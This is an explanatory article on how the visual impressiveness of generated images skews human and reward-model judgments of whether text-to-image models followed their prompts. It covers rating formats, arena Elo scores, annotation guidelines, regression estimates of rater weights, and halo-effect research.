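# How visual impressiveness distorts human judgments of instruction following in generative models

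## What can go wrong when people judge whether a model followed an instruction?

Text-to-image generators turn a written request, the prompt, into a picture. No formula can settle how good the picture is, so developers show raters two or more pictures made from the same prompt and ask which is better. They use these opinions, which number in the millions on the largest public sites, to rank models and train new ones. But raters weigh at least two things: whether a picture contains what the prompt describes, and how good it looks. They may choose a better-looking picture over one that follows the prompt more closely. *Attractive Faces Skew Text-to-Image Reward Models and Leaderboards* (2026) documents one case, in which pretty faces skew both the votes on portraits and the rankings based on those votes.

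In an invented example, a prompt sets five requirements that anyone can check: a red bicycle, a white fence behind it, three tulips in its basket, a black cat to the left of the bicycle, and a sign that reads OPEN. One generator returns a plain picture, a flat midday snapshot that meets all five. Another returns a striking picture, with low sun, mist over the grass and every hair of the cat in focus, but it meets only three of the requirements because the basket holds five tulips and there is no sign.

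### Faithfulness, aesthetic quality and visual impressiveness

Faithfulness is how fully an output does what the prompt asked. For images, it means the same as instruction following or prompt adherence. Annotators for *HPSv3++* (2026), a project that trains models to score images, judge it by criteria including object counts, actions, spatial relations, gaze direction and written text. *Seeing Isn't Believing* (2026) separates completeness (is everything there?) from accuracy (is what is there correct?). The missing sign is a failure of completeness, and the two extra tulips are a failure of accuracy. A checklist score is the share of yes/no questions, drawn from the prompt, that an image satisfies. The plain bicycle image scores 1.0 and the striking one 0.6.

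Aesthetic quality is how good an output looks, whatever the prompt asked for. Raters for *Learning Multi-dimensional Human Preference for Text-to-Image Generation* (2024) assessed it by composition, light contrast, colour matching, clarity, tone and style. It is hard to separate from faithfulness because a prompt can ask for a particular look. If the bicycle prompt had mentioned low sun and mist, the plain picture's flat light would count against its faithfulness. *KnowVis* (2026), a benchmark of world knowledge in image models, classifies visual appeal as aesthetics and compliance with an explicitly requested visual attribute as instruction following.

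Visual impressiveness is narrower. It is the immediate appeal that comes from lighting, detail, polish, realism or attractive subjects, and it affects people before they check details such as the number of tulips. It may differ from a considered aesthetic judgment, since a designer could find the misty bicycle kitsch and still be drawn to it.

Papers use the word "fidelity" in different senses. *Toward Verifiable and Reproducible Human Evaluation for Text-to-Image Generation* (Otani, Togashi and colleagues, 2023) uses it for how much an image looks like a real photograph, while *HPSv3++* uses "text-following fidelity" for how well an image matches the prompt. A high fidelity score for the striking bicycle could therefore mean either that it looks real or that it matches the prompt.

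### How raters give their judgments, and where the judgments go

On a rating scale, a rater scores one image at a time, often from 1 to 5. In a ranking, the rater orders several images from best to worst. In a pairwise vote, the rater chooses between two outputs made from the same prompt, sometimes with the option of a tie. Otani and colleagues surveyed 37 text-to-image papers and found that only 20 used human raters. Ten of these had raters pick the best image, nine used rankings and three used scales, with some overlap. None of the 20 reported how far the raters agreed with one another. Some projects combine formats. Annotators for *ImageReward* (2023) first rated each image on seven-level scales for overall quality, match with the text and fidelity, then ranked all the images for the prompt.

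For judging taste, comparison seems to work best. In *Preferences Order, Ratings Anchor* (2026), experts compared paintings in pairs and also rated the same paintings from 1 to 5. Rankings built from the pairwise choices separated good, middling and poor paintings more often than rankings built from the ratings (0.92 against 0.86). However, pairwise choices don't show how good a painting is in absolute terms, since the winner of a pair may only have been compared with a weak alternative.

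Raters appear to agree more about faithfulness when they check a prompt in parts than when they compare two images side by side. Wiles, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Revisiting Text-to-Image Evaluation with Gecko*, had raters judge how well the same images matched their prompts in four formats. They measured agreement with Krippendorff's alpha, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance. Agreement was 0.66 to 0.82 when raters marked the prompt word by word, depending on the generator and the prompts, but side-by-side votes scored below 0.5 in six of twelve model comparisons. The format also changed which generator came last. On one set of prompts, Imagen had the lowest average on a rating scale, while Stable Diffusion 1.5 had the lowest on yes/no questions. Eldesokey, Ramazanova and colleagues (2026), in *Skill-Aligned Annotation for Reliable Evaluation in Text-to-Image Generation*,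 saw a similar effect for lettering inside images. Agreement rose from 0.63 with one yes/no question about the whole text to 0.89 with a separate judgment of each word. A likely reason is that a question such as whether an image shows three tulips has a right answer, and raters find it more reliably when asked about that detail alone. Designers in *TASTE* (2026) also agreed more about whether a design fitted its description than about its colour harmony.

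Public rankings nevertheless rely on pairwise votes. They are compiled by sites called arenas, where a visitor sees two images, with the models' names hidden, and clicks on one. In *Visual Generation in the New Era*, Wu, Yang and colleagues (2026) call arenas the de facto gold standard for overall comparison, but warn that they provide "no diagnostic information". A model can rank high even if it fails at spelling or spatial layout.

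Human votes are also used to train preference reward models, which predict which output people will prefer. Familiar examples are ImageReward, PickScore and HPSv2. Developers use these models' scores to choose among candidate images, compare generators, and fine-tune a generator until its images score higher. *Bias at the End of the Score* (2026) contrasts preference reward models with single-purpose scorers such as CLIPScore, which compares the image with the text, and LAION Aesthetic, which rates an image without seeing the prompt. A preference reward model combines prompt fit and visual appeal in whatever proportion its raters did. Sometimes the instructions to raters set that proportion in advance. Annotators for *Human Preference Score v2* (2023) were told to rank a clearly more beautiful image first even if the other fitted the prompt better.

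### From votes to scores

An arena needs one number per model. Most arenas get it from the Bradley–Terry model, a statistical model that turns pairwise votes into one score *s* per item:

$$P(A \text{ beats } B) = \frac{1}{1+\exp(-(s_A - s_B))}$$

The gap between two scores determines how often each side wins. With equal scores, each side wins half the time, and with a gap of 1, the higher-scoring side wins 73% of the time. Fitting finds the scores that make the recorded votes most probable. *GenAI Arena* (2024), an image arena, counts a tie as half a win for each side.

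Sites then convert the scores to the Elo scale, familiar from chess. *ArtifactArena* (2026) gives the conversion as

$$R = 1000 + \frac{400}{\ln 10}\, s$$

so one unit of *s* is worth about 174 Elo points. A lead of 400 points means odds of ten to one. A lead of 100 points, the worked example in *GenAI Arena*, means that the leader wins about 64% of the time. The 1000 is a convention, since adding the same amount to every score leaves all the predictions as they were.

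Now suppose that 70 of 100 raters choose the striking bicycle. The gap in scores is ln(0.7/0.3), or about 0.85, which is 147 Elo points. To see where those points come from, write each image's score as a weighted sum of its beauty *b* and its faithfulness *f*:

$$s = w_b\, b + w_f\, f$$

Give the plain picture a beauty of 0.4 and the striking one 0.9, and use the checklist scores, 1.0 and 0.6, for faithfulness. The striking picture gains 0.5 in beauty and loses 0.4 in faithfulness, so

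$$0.5\, w_b - 0.4\, w_f = 0.85$$

This is one equation with two unknowns. It fits a crowd that ignores the prompt (*w_f* = 0, *w_b* = 1.7) and a crowd that cares a great deal about both the prompt and beauty (*w_f* = 5, *w_b* = 5.7), because both would cast the same 70 votes. A single noisy vote gives even less information, and a million more votes on the same two pictures would only measure the 0.85 more precisely.

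A different pair would distinguish the two crowds, such as two equally attractive pictures of bicycles with checklist scores of 1.0 and 0.6. The first crowd would split evenly, while 88% of the second would choose the faithful picture. Estimating the weights therefore requires many pairs in which beauty and faithfulness vary independently, plus a separate measurement of each.

*VisionReward* (Xu, Huang and colleagues, 2024) applies this principle in a real system. A vision-language model (a model that reads both images and text) answers dozens of yes/no questions about features of an image such as its composition, colours, lighting and faces, and another model grades how well the image matches the prompt. Logistic regression on 44,000 human choices then determines the weights for the answers and the grade. Prompt match received the largest weight, 2.354. The next largest was 0.583, for the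 image not being empty.

The weight on prompt match can't be compared directly with the others, because prompt match is a graded score and the other answers are yes or no. Its size therefore doesn't show that faithfulness dominates. The attributes also overlap, which made some weights negative, and Xu and colleagues set those to zero. "Are the colors beautiful?" ended with a weight of zero even though images with beautiful colours tended to win, presumably because the weights on other questions already accounted for the effect. So even a large regression of this kind gives only a rough idea of what raters valued.

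### Three reasons why the striking image wins

Even with better weights, we would still not know the reason for the 70 votes. Raters may have made a trade-off, noticing that the sign was missing but preferring the misty picture anyway. They may have been influenced by a halo effect, the tendency of one good quality to raise a person's judgment of an unrelated quality. In that case, they believed that the striking picture followed the prompt better than it did. Or they may have voted mostly on looks because they never counted the tulips or looked for the sign.

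A small extension of the weighted sum shows why votes cannot separate these. Let *c* be the share of requirements that the rater really checks, and *h* the strength of the halo. The faithfulness that the rater perceives is then roughly *cf* + *hb*, leaving out a constant that is the same for both pictures, and the score becomes

$$s = (w_b + h\,w_f)\, b + c\,w_f\, f$$

A regression on votes estimates only one coefficient for beauty and one for faithfulness. The beauty coefficient could be large because raters value beauty or because a strong halo effect makes beautiful outputs seem more faithful. The faithfulness coefficient could be small because raters don't care whether the model followed the instruction or because they don't check. Separating these causes requires other data.

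Asking raters two questions instead of one can reveal a trade-off. A rater may say that the plain bicycle fits the prompt better and still vote for the striking one. Raters can judge appearance and prompt fit differently. In *From Structural Feedback to Prompt Policies* (2026), people compared images from two systems that rewrite prompts, using captions from the COCO photo collection. One system won on aesthetics for 71% of prompts and lost on 15%, but on consistency with the prompt it won 31% and lost 36%. A halo effect is still possible, since without one the system might have lost by more on consistency. Raters who make this trade-off don't need correcting. The remedy is to report adherence and appearance separately, as *CoBind* (2026) does, so that gains in the two do not merge into one verdict.

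Asking about faithfulness separately doesn't fix a halo effect, because the image's looks also raise the answer to that question. To test for this, researchers can add low sun and mist to the plain bicycle image, change nothing else, and see whether its rating for prompt match goes up. Screening out careless raters may do little, since careful raters can make the same mistake. Narrower questions are more likely to help, because lighting has much less room to affect the answer to "How many tulips are in the basket?" than the answer to "How well does this match?"

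Raters who overlook details tend to respond quickly, agree poorly with one another and give high scores to everything. Otani and colleagues found this pattern in a pilot on the crowdsourcing site Mechanical Turk, where raters scored Stable Diffusion images from 1 to 5.

| Rater group | Median time per task | Agreement on prompt match (alpha) | Mean prompt match | Mean realism |
|---|---|---|---|---|
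| Lightest screening | 12 seconds | 0.10 | 4.63 | 3.81 |
| "Masters", workers with a good record | 25 seconds | 0.44 | 4.18 | 2.65 |

The hurried group gave higher marks on both questions. Better screening, more time and a forced checklist are the obvious remedies.

More time may not be enough, because people can look straight at a detail and miss it. Deng (2026), in *Attention Capture Is Not Detection*, used webcams to track the gaze of 59 people while they judged whether AI had altered parts of photographs. The size of the altered area determined whether viewers looked at it, but whether they then recognised the change depended mainly on how plausible it was. An implausible edit (a toaster in place of a dog) roughly doubled the odds of a correct judgment compared with a plausible one (a cat). Five tulips in a basket are as plausible as three, so people checking an image against a prompt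 might miss a wrong count in the same way. This is only an analogy, because Deng's viewers were looking for edits and had no prompt to check against.

Halo and oversight are the hardest pair to tell apart. With oversight, raters give both bicycles the benefit of the doubt, so the gap between their faithfulness ratings should shrink towards zero. A halo should favour the more striking bicycle. But a rater who hasn't checked the details may guess from the looks, in which case both effects are present. Making that rater count the tulips helps either way.

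### Preference and error

A person can prefer the striking bicycle without making a mistake, but a person who believes it has a sign is wrong. To tell the two apart, a researcher can point to where the sign should be and ask again. Someone who simply preferred that bicycle will keep their vote, while someone who thought the sign was there may change it.

In *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) argue from ratings of text that many recorded "preferences" are not genuine. One annotator scored the same exchange of greetings 10, 50 and 100 out of 100 on different occasions. The researchers call a response like this, with no opinion behind it, a non-attitude, and would exclude it or give it less weight. For measurement artifacts, such as a rating from someone who misread the task, they recommend a better instrument or better screening. For constructed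 preferences, which people form on the spot from whatever stands out, they recommend better questions and cautious interpretation. They would use only genuine preferences, which hold up over time and under rewording, in training without adjustment.

For images, constructed preferences seem to be the main concern. Raters notice mist more easily than a missing sign, so a sincere trade-off might reverse if the voting page listed the requirements next to the pictures. Ghafouri and colleagues also point out that consistency checks can't distinguish a rater who always reads "better" as "prettier" from one who always reads it as "closer to the prompt", since both will pass every check.

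Choosing the more striking picture can be reasonable, because people often type a few loose details and would be happy with any attractive result. Someone who wanted a pleasing bicycle for a desktop background makes no mistake by choosing the misty one with five tulips. Under the guidelines in *KnowVis*, overall satisfaction depends on the task. Strong presentation may partly make up for minor errors in open-ended tasks, while an error in the core facts can outweigh good looks in tasks that depend on knowledge. A shopkeeper who needs the bicycle for a flyer is closer to the second case, because the sign matters most.

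The defence applies when a rater knowingly makes a trade-off, not when the rater mistakenly thinks the sign is there. It is also weaker when the voter did not write the prompt. An arena visitor who typed the request knows whether the tulips mattered, but a paid annotator working through other people's prompts has to guess.

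## How much does instruction following count when raters choose the better image?

Researchers usually give paid annotators guidelines, which can settle in advance how much the prompt counts. Three large datasets of human choices between images came out in 2023, and each team instructed its raters differently.

### What the guidelines asked for

For *Pick-a-Pic*, Kirstain, Polyak and colleagues (2023) asked people only for their personal preference. Users of their web app typed their own prompt, saw two images, and picked the one they preferred or called a tie. A new image then replaced the loser, and users could keep choosing until they changed the prompt. More than 6,000 people used the app, and they were free to weigh beauty against the prompt as they liked. Unlike hired annotators, they could also compare each image with the picture they had in mind. Kirstain and colleagues point out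 that this mental picture may be incomplete and that the prompt may lack details. Users can therefore choose an image because it matches something they wanted but never typed.

The annotators for ImageRewardDB, the dataset behind *ImageReward*, came through a professional annotation company and worked with prompts that other people had written. Their guidelines covered text-image alignment, fidelity and harmlessness, and said that for most tasks "fidelity and harmlessness are more important than image-text alignment". The exception was an image that clearly matched the text better and fell only slightly short on the other two. Fidelity mostly meant that things had the right shape, so a Spider-Man with three legs failed, but the top mark also required a beautiful picture. Ranking fidelity above alignment must have mattered often, because annotators found body problems, such as malformed limbs,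 in about 21% of images.

Human Preference Dataset v2 (HPD v2), the dataset behind *Human Preference Score v2*, gives the most weight to looks. Its annotators had to rank images by "universal and personal aesthetic appeal". In hard cases, they had to put the more attractive and better-made image first, even if another fit the prompt better; if the images looked about equally good, they had to read the prompt carefully and give more weight to the match, so faithfulness was in effect a tie-breaker.

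The worked examples in the HPD v2 guidelines are less extreme than the rule allows. In one, the prompt asks for a cat with two horns, and a cat with elf ears ranks above a blurred cat with severe structural faults. Most people would probably agree with that ranking. But the rule's wording also covers a choice between a gorgeous image that omits part of the prompt and a decent one that follows it fully.

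In HPD v2, the misty bicycle picture wins as long as the annotator finds it clearly more beautiful. In ImageRewardDB, the plain one probably wins because it matches the prompt much better and has no malformed parts. In Pick-a-Pic, the result depends on who typed the prompt. So part of the preference for attractive images in HPD v2 comes from the researchers' rule.

Some later projects did this differently. Annotators for *Learning Multi-dimensional Human Preference for Text-to-Image Generation* rated aesthetics, detail and alignment separately, then gave an overall score that combined these aspects with their own preferences. Three people judged each pair.

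The pictures in the 2023 datasets come from generators such as Stable Diffusion 1.4, Stable Diffusion 2.1 and DALL·E 2, which newer models have long overtaken, but researchers still use the votes. *FestDPO* (2026) draws on a later release of Pick-a-Pic with 851,293 pairs. *Towards General Preference Alignment* (2026) trains image generators on the first release, and *Personalize at Test Time* (2026) uses that release to fit personal rewards for 631 of its most active users.

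Researchers can easily lose track of how the votes were collected. *Towards General Preference Alignment* describes the HPS v2 data as 25,205 choices from a Discord community, but that description matches the first version of the dataset. The second version has about 798,000 choices, made by contractors under the beauty-first rule.

The reward models trained on these datasets also remained in use. Parthasarathy, Collins and Stephenson (2025) tested PickScore, HPSv2 and ImageReward as automated judges in *What Makes a Good Generated Image?*, which appeared at the AAAI conference in 2026.

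### How well beauty alone predicts the votes

If the guidelines shaped the votes, looks alone should predict the winner more accurately in some of the three datasets than in others. Researchers have run two simple scorers on all three: an aesthetics predictor that doesn't use the prompt, and CLIP, which compares the image with the prompt. The table gives the share of human choices that each scorer predicted. The Pick-a-Pic figures come from Kirstain and colleagues, and the rest come from *Human Preference Score v2*.

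| Predictor | Pick-a-Pic | ImageRewardDB | HPD v2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guessing | 56.8% | 50% | 50% |
| Aesthetics predictor | 56.8% | 57.4% | 76.8% |
| CLIP | 60.8% | 57.1% | 65.1% |
| Another person | 68.0% | 65.3% | 78.1% |

(Guessing scores above 50% on Pick-a-Pic because the scoring gives half a point when either the user or the predictor calls a tie.)

In HPD v2, a program that doesn't see the prompt predicts an annotator's choice almost as well as another annotator does. In Pick-a-Pic, where people judged images generated from their own prompts, the same kind of program does no better than guessing. This pattern fits the annotation guidelines well. ImageRewardDB falls in between, and beauty and prompt match are about equally weak predictors of its annotators' choices.

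The datasets differ in their images as well as their guidelines. The HPD v2 test set compares images from nine generators of very uneven quality, along with some real photographs. Annotators comparing Stable Diffusion 2.0 with the much cruder GLIDE agreed on the winner 93% of the time, but they agreed only 65% of the time when comparing it with its predecessor, Stable Diffusion 1.4. An aesthetics predictor can easily pick out a crude image, so a test set with many of them will make looks seem decisive. The Pick-a-Pic images come from a narrower family of models, so crude images were less common.

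The Pick-a-Pic test set contains only 500 examples, so CLIP's four-point lead over the aesthetics predictor amounts to about 20 right answers. CLIP is also a crude measure of faithfulness, so its low score doesn't mean that users ignored their prompts. To separate the effect of the guidelines from the effect of the images, researchers would have to give the same image pairs to two groups of raters with different guidelines.

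### Which qualities go with the overall choice

A more direct approach is to ask the same rater about several qualities of the same two images. Parthasarathy and colleagues did this with more than 40 raters and images from 14 open models on ImgSys, a public arena. The prompts came from PartiPrompts, a standard set of 1,632 test prompts. For each pair, the rater marked on a five-step scale which image was better overall, then which was better on each of six attributes: aesthetics, artifacts, anatomy, style, compositional correctness and object adherence. Raters could mark an attribute as not relevant.

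Raters' overall choice correlated closely with aesthetics and every other attribute except object adherence, which is whether an image contains the objects in the prompt. Parthasarathy and colleagues suggest that object adherence is possibly "relatively unimportant for human image preferences". Taken at face value, this would mean that people hardly mind if a requested object is missing.

Object adherence is only one part of instruction following. Parthasarathy and colleagues told raters that compositional correctness meant the prompt's location and count details, and that style meant its "stylistic/color details". In the bicycle example, the missing sign would be a failure of object adherence. Five tulips instead of three, or a cat on the wrong side, would be a failure of composition, and a blue bicycle would probably count under style. Composition and style both tracked the overall choice,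 so the study suggests at most that missing objects mattered little to these raters on these prompts.

The strong correlations may also be misleading, because the same person gave all seven judgments of a pair. A halo effect could have raised the correlation between composition and the overall choice even if composition had no influence on the vote. An image either contains a tiger or it doesn't, so object adherence may have the weakest correlation partly because a halo affects it least. Experiments that change the wording of the question, including one with faces, test this better.

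The raters were all AI researchers, but their taste doesn't seem unusual. To check for bias, Parthasarathy and colleagues had college students rate part of the data, and the two groups' ratings correlated at 0.75 to 0.88, depending on the attribute. Model scores based on the researchers' votes also correlated at 0.87 with the scores on ImgSys.

But the raters' reliability on individual pairs is harder to judge, because only one person rated each pair. Parthasarathy and colleagues calculated agreement over the ratings that each model received. This can show that raters had similar views of Stable Diffusion 1.5, for example, but not that two of them would have chosen the same picture of a tiger.

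### Why a rare failure has a low correlation

Restriction of range could make the correlation low even if every rater cared a great deal about missing objects. If nearly all the images contain everything the prompt asked for, raters must base most of their votes on something else.

A small calculation shows how strong the effect can be. Suppose that a rater cares twice as much about objects as about looks. For each pair, let *o* be 1 if only the first image contains all the objects, −1 if only the second does, and 0 if they are level. Let *a* be 1 if the first image looks better and −1 if the second does. The rater's overall mark, positive when the first image wins, is

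$$m = 2o + a$$

Because 2 is larger than 1, this rater chooses the complete image every time the two differ in objects, even if the other one is prettier. Now let *p* be the share of pairs in which they differ. Assume that each image is equally likely to be the complete one or the prettier one, and that completeness has nothing to do with looks. The correlations with the overall mark are then

$$r_{\text{objects}} = \frac{2\sqrt{p}}{\sqrt{4p+1}}, \qquad r_{\text{looks}} = \frac{1}{\sqrt{4p+1}}$$

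| Share of pairs that differ in objects | Correlation of objects with overall mark | Correlation of looks with overall mark |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0.89 | 0.45 |
| 20% | 0.67 | 0.75 |
| 10% | 0.53 | 0.85 |
| 5% | 0.41 | 0.91 |
| 2% | 0.27 | 0.96 |

The rater is the same person in every row and always votes against an image with a missing object. Only the prompts change, getting easier from row to row. If the prompt is just "a red bicycle", perhaps one pair in 20 has an image without a bicycle. The rater votes against that image but chooses the better-looking one in the other 19 pairs, so the correlations make it look as if the rater cares mainly about beauty.

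Something like this may have happened in the study by Parthasarathy and colleagues. Its example prompts include "the Taj Mahal at sunrise" and "a tiger standing by some flowers", and most of the 14 models can presumably draw a tiger. Counts and positions are harder, so images will differ more often in composition than in objects. That would explain why composition tracked the overall choice and objects did not. Looks probably varied a lot too, since some of the models, such as Playground v2.5 and ColorfulXL-Lightning, were specially tuned for aesthetics.

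Careless ratings of object adherence could also produce a low correlation, but that seems less likely. When Parthasarathy and colleagues gave the same pairs to GPT-4o, its judgments correlated with the human ones at 0.50 for objects and only 0.38 for aesthetics. This is compatible with restriction of range, because if both images contain the tiger, two judges can agree that the images are tied on objects while raters still prefer one overall for some other reason.

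This doesn't prove that the raters cared about objects, because PartiPrompts also contains long and difficult prompts, and some of the 14 models were weak. Knowing how often the complete image won when only one of the two was complete would be more informative than knowing the correlation. For the imaginary rater, that figure is 100% in every row of the table.

### ByteDance's estimate of the weights

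A regression can show how much raters weigh beauty and faithfulness more accurately than correlations can, because it estimates the effect of each quality with the others held equal. *MEF* (2025), which presents ByteDance's Magic Evaluation Framework, reports a regression based on votes from two separate arenas. The researchers wrote 377 prompts and used them in both. In the public arena, more than a thousand people, including designers, film and media workers and AI enthusiasts, cast 106,287 valid votes. In the expert arena, a trained panel, typically of fewer than 20 people, cast another 62,736.

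The panel also scored images from six of the models on a scale from 1 to 5 for prompt following, structural accuracy and aesthetic quality. Structural accuracy means that things are complete and physically plausible, so malformed hands count against it. Each model made four images per prompt, and two experts scored them independently. The researchers then used logistic regression to estimate how much each score affected an image's chance of winning a vote.

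ByteDance's controls were stricter than those in the study by Parthasarathy and colleagues. Experts learned to score prompt following without regard to beauty or structure, unless an error changed the image's meaning. They had to reach at least 85% agreement with the existing panel on an entrance test. Test items with known answers made up 5% of their work, and inspectors rechecked a quarter of it.

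The training seems to have worked. For the four experts whose figures *MEF* reports, the correlation between prompt following and aesthetic quality was between 0.09 and 0.15, low enough for the regression to separate their effects.

The next table shows the results for three groups of voters. The middle columns show how far an image's win rate rises above 50% when it is one standard deviation better than its rival on one quality and equal on the other two. The last column, which isn't in *MEF*, converts the win rates into Bradley–Terry scores to show roughly how many standard deviations of extra beauty would offset a loss of one standard deviation in prompt following.

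| Voters | Prompt following | Structural accuracy | Aesthetic quality | Beauty needed to compensate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| General users | +12.5 points | +0.7 | +7.1 | 1.8 |
| Designers | +26.0 | +10.0 | +22.1 | 1.2 |
| Experts | +37.7 | +14.2 | +10.9 | 4.4 |

For general users, for example, a 62.5% win rate means a score gap of 0.51, and a 57.1% win rate means a gap of 0.29. The first gap is about 1.8 times the second.

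Prompt following has the largest effect in every group, contrary to what the finding on object adherence might suggest. But the groups differ in how much beauty it takes to make up for a failure to follow the prompt. Experts need more than twice as much as general users, and designers, who come from both arenas, need the least.

All three effects are smaller for general users than for experts. One reason is that general users' votes were less decisive. They called more ties, and the best and worst models listed were 100 Elo points apart in the public arena, compared with 205 in the expert arena. Another reason is that experts gave the quality scores even when general users cast the votes. The figure of 12.5 points may be low because general users missed faults that the experts saw, or because they noticed them and didn't mind.

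The experts' weights have a different weakness because they partly reflect ByteDance's own standard. The entrance test requires 85% agreement with the panel, which keeps out careless people but also careful people who would balance beauty and faithfulness differently.

### Does the kind of prompt matter?

The researchers also estimated the experts' weights separately for five kinds of prompt. They use the results to explain the scores of Midjourney V6.1, whose images were among the most beautiful from the six models but matched their prompts worst. The last column below, again calculated from their scores, is Midjourney's average for prompt following minus the average of the other five models.

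| Kind of prompt | Prompt following | Structural accuracy | Aesthetic quality | Midjourney's Elo score | Midjourney's gap in prompt following |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Art | +32.7 points | +12.5 | +10.4 | 1003 | −0.35 |
| Entertainment | +35.8 | +15.1 | +10.9 | 964 | −0.55 |
| Functional design | +38.5 | +18.6 | +9.4 | 936 | −0.78 |
| Aesthetic design | +38.6 | +13.9 | +10.0 | 931 | −0.68 |
| Film | +40.6 | +11.3 | +8.7 | 910 | −0.89 |

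Experts gave prompt following the least weight in art, where Midjourney did best. According to *MEF*, Midjourney's visual impact in art partly made up for its weak prompt following. This would be a good example of raters choosing a striking image despite its omissions. Their choice would be reasonable, since people who ask for art may well want visual impact.

A simpler explanation is that Midjourney trailed the other models in prompt following by less on art prompts (0.35 points) than on film prompts (0.89). Its Elo scores fall almost in step as this gap widens, while the weight on prompt following changes much less, from 32.7 to 40.6. Both explanations may be partly right, but the table doesn't show that the look of Midjourney's images made up for weaker prompt following in art. The weight on aesthetic quality hardly changes across the five kinds of prompt, and it is no higher for aesthetic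 design, such as fashion posters and logos, than for art or entertainment.

Votes on the two leading models give slightly better evidence of how looks affect raters' choices. GPT-4o scored higher for prompt following (4.52 against 4.23), and Seedream 3.0 scored higher for beauty (3.39 against 3.17). Experts put GPT-4o ahead by 27 Elo points, while the public put Seedream ahead by 17, as we would expect if the public gives relatively more weight to looks than experts do. But a 17-point lead means winning about 52% of the votes, and the researchers allow a margin of uncertainty up to 20 points wide for each model. Seedream is also ByteDance's own model, so an outside replication would be useful.

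### Why the two studies seem to disagree

In both studies, better-looking images won more votes, and at least some kinds of instruction following mattered too. The results seem to conflict over how much it mattered, with Parthasarathy and colleagues' suggesting that object adherence is unimportant and ByteDance's putting prompt following first. Much of this is probably because they measured different things. ByteDance's experts gave a single score for everything the prompt asked for, while Parthasarathy and colleagues split instruction following into objects, composition and style.

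The prompts also differ. The ByteDance researchers criticise PartiPrompts and similar sets because each prompt typically tests only one ability. Their own prompts combine up to four, and the models often failed them. When a prompt called for several things of the same kind with different features, such as three purple gemstones and one pink one, GPT-4o passed 81% of the checks and Midjourney 12%. Differences this large gave voters many chances to favour the image that followed the prompt better.

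The studies also disagree about structure. Anatomy and artifacts tracked the overall choice in the study by Parthasarathy and colleagues, but structural accuracy had almost no effect on general users in ByteDance's study. *MEF*'s explanation amounts to restriction of range. The models were already fairly good at structure, so most remaining errors were small ones, in hands or background objects, that general users tolerated. Models still lost votes for serious errors such as malformed limbs.

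ByteDance's headline result also depends on range, because it measures effects in standard deviations. The six models' average scores run from 3.36 to 4.52 for prompt following but only from 3.07 to 3.39 for beauty, so the spread in prompt following is about three times as large. If individual images varied in the same proportion, one standard deviation of prompt following would equal about three times as many points on the scale as one of beauty. An extra point for beauty would then win more votes from general users and designers than an extra point for prompt following, although experts would still favour prompt following. Neither way of comparing them is the correct one, because a point for beauty and a point for prompt following have no common unit. Which matters more depends on how large the difference in beauty is and how much of the prompt the image omits.

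ByteDance also gave its voters guidance. The scoring standard in *MEF* bases an overall vote mainly on how well the image follows the prompt, but also on structure and beauty. This is nearly the reverse of the rule for HPD v2. Voters who followed it would weight prompt following heavily whatever their own taste, just as HPD v2's annotators would favour looks. Of the projects described here, Pick-a-Pic comes closest to showing what people choose when nobody has told them what to value, but its users never rated prompt following separately.

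## Does an attractive image seem more accurate than it is?

If Pick-a-Pic had asked its users to rate prompt following separately, the ratings would have been useful only if an image's looks didn't affect them. Psychologists have doubted for a century that people can rate one quality of something without letting its other qualities sway them. Most of their evidence comes from judgments about people, though, and only some of it applies to a rater counting tulips in an image.

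### Halo effects in judgments of people

The psychologist Edward Thorndike named the halo effect in 1920. *Procedures in employment psychology*, an early textbook, repeats some of his figures, which come from one judge's ratings of 137 aviation cadets. The judge's scores for intelligence correlated at 0.58 with leadership, 0.64 with character and 0.51 with physique. The correlation with physique is suspicious because a cadet's build should have little to do with his intelligence. If image raters behave the same way, their scores for beauty and faithfulness will be correlated even when the two qualities are unrelated.

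But a correlation is weak evidence of a halo. Nisbett and Wilson (1977), in *The Halo Effect*, point out that good qualities may actually occur together. They add that differences in taste can also produce the correlation. One image rater might love clean product shots and take "matches the prompt" to mean that all the objects are there. Another might love moody scenes and take it to mean that the atmosphere is right. Each rater would give an image similar scores for beauty and match, but the two would favor different images, and neither score would have influenced the other. Only an experiment that changes one quality and leaves the other alone can demonstrate a halo.

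In 1972, Karen Dion, Ellen Berscheid and Elaine Walster asked students to guess what people were like from college yearbook photographs, which other judges had sorted into attractive, average and unattractive. Dion (1990), in *Stereotyping Based on Physical Attractiveness*, recalls that the students thought attractive people had more desirable personalities and would have more success in most areas of life. Feingold (1992) combined the results of many studies and also found that people see the good-looking as more intelligent, sociable and mentally healthy, although real links between looks and personality or mental ability are mostly trivial. Dion came to think that looks mainly affect beliefs about social ease and competence.

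A weakness of the yearbook design is that attractive and unattractive people differ in more than attractiveness. Gulati, Martínez-Garcia and colleagues avoided this in *What is beautiful is still good* (2024) by running 462 faces through a beauty filter, so each person appeared in an original and a beautified version. Each of the 2,748 raters scored ten images and never saw both versions of the same person. The filter raised attractiveness ratings by a median of one point on a seven-point scale, and also raised ratings of intelligence, trustworthiness, sociability and happiness.

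Attractiveness predicted the other ratings, especially intelligence, less well among the beautified faces. This may be partly because the filter improved the least attractive faces most, which left less variation in attractiveness. But the slope relating attractiveness to intelligence also fell, which a narrower range would not necessarily cause, so the halo effect itself may have weakened.

Participants in these experiments couldn't see how intelligent the person in the photograph was, so they judged by looks. Image raters who guess an image's accuracy from its looks are in a similar position. If halo effects occurred only when people guessed this way, making raters check the image against the prompt would be enough to prevent the bias.

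Nisbett and Wilson tested whether halos persist when people have all the information they need. They showed 118 University of Michigan students a seven-minute interview with a Belgian psychology instructor who spoke English with a marked accent. He was warm and respectful of his students in one version, and cold and distrustful in the other. The students liked the warm version much more (5.48 against 3.18 on an eight-point scale). His appearance, mannerisms and accent were the same in both, but most of those who saw the warm version found his appearance appealing, while most of those who saw the cold version found it irritating. Ratings of his mannerisms and accent shifted in the same direction. To check that he hadn't simply smiled more in the warm version, Nisbett and Wilson showed the interviews without sound to 34 other students, who rated his appearance and mannerisms almost the same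 in both versions.

Most of the students asked said, wrongly, that their liking for the instructor had not affected their other ratings. Those who saw the cold version reversed cause and effect, saying that his looks, mannerisms and accent had made them like him less. Most kept to their denials when the experimenters pressed them. We would therefore learn very little by asking image raters whether beauty influenced their scores for prompt match.

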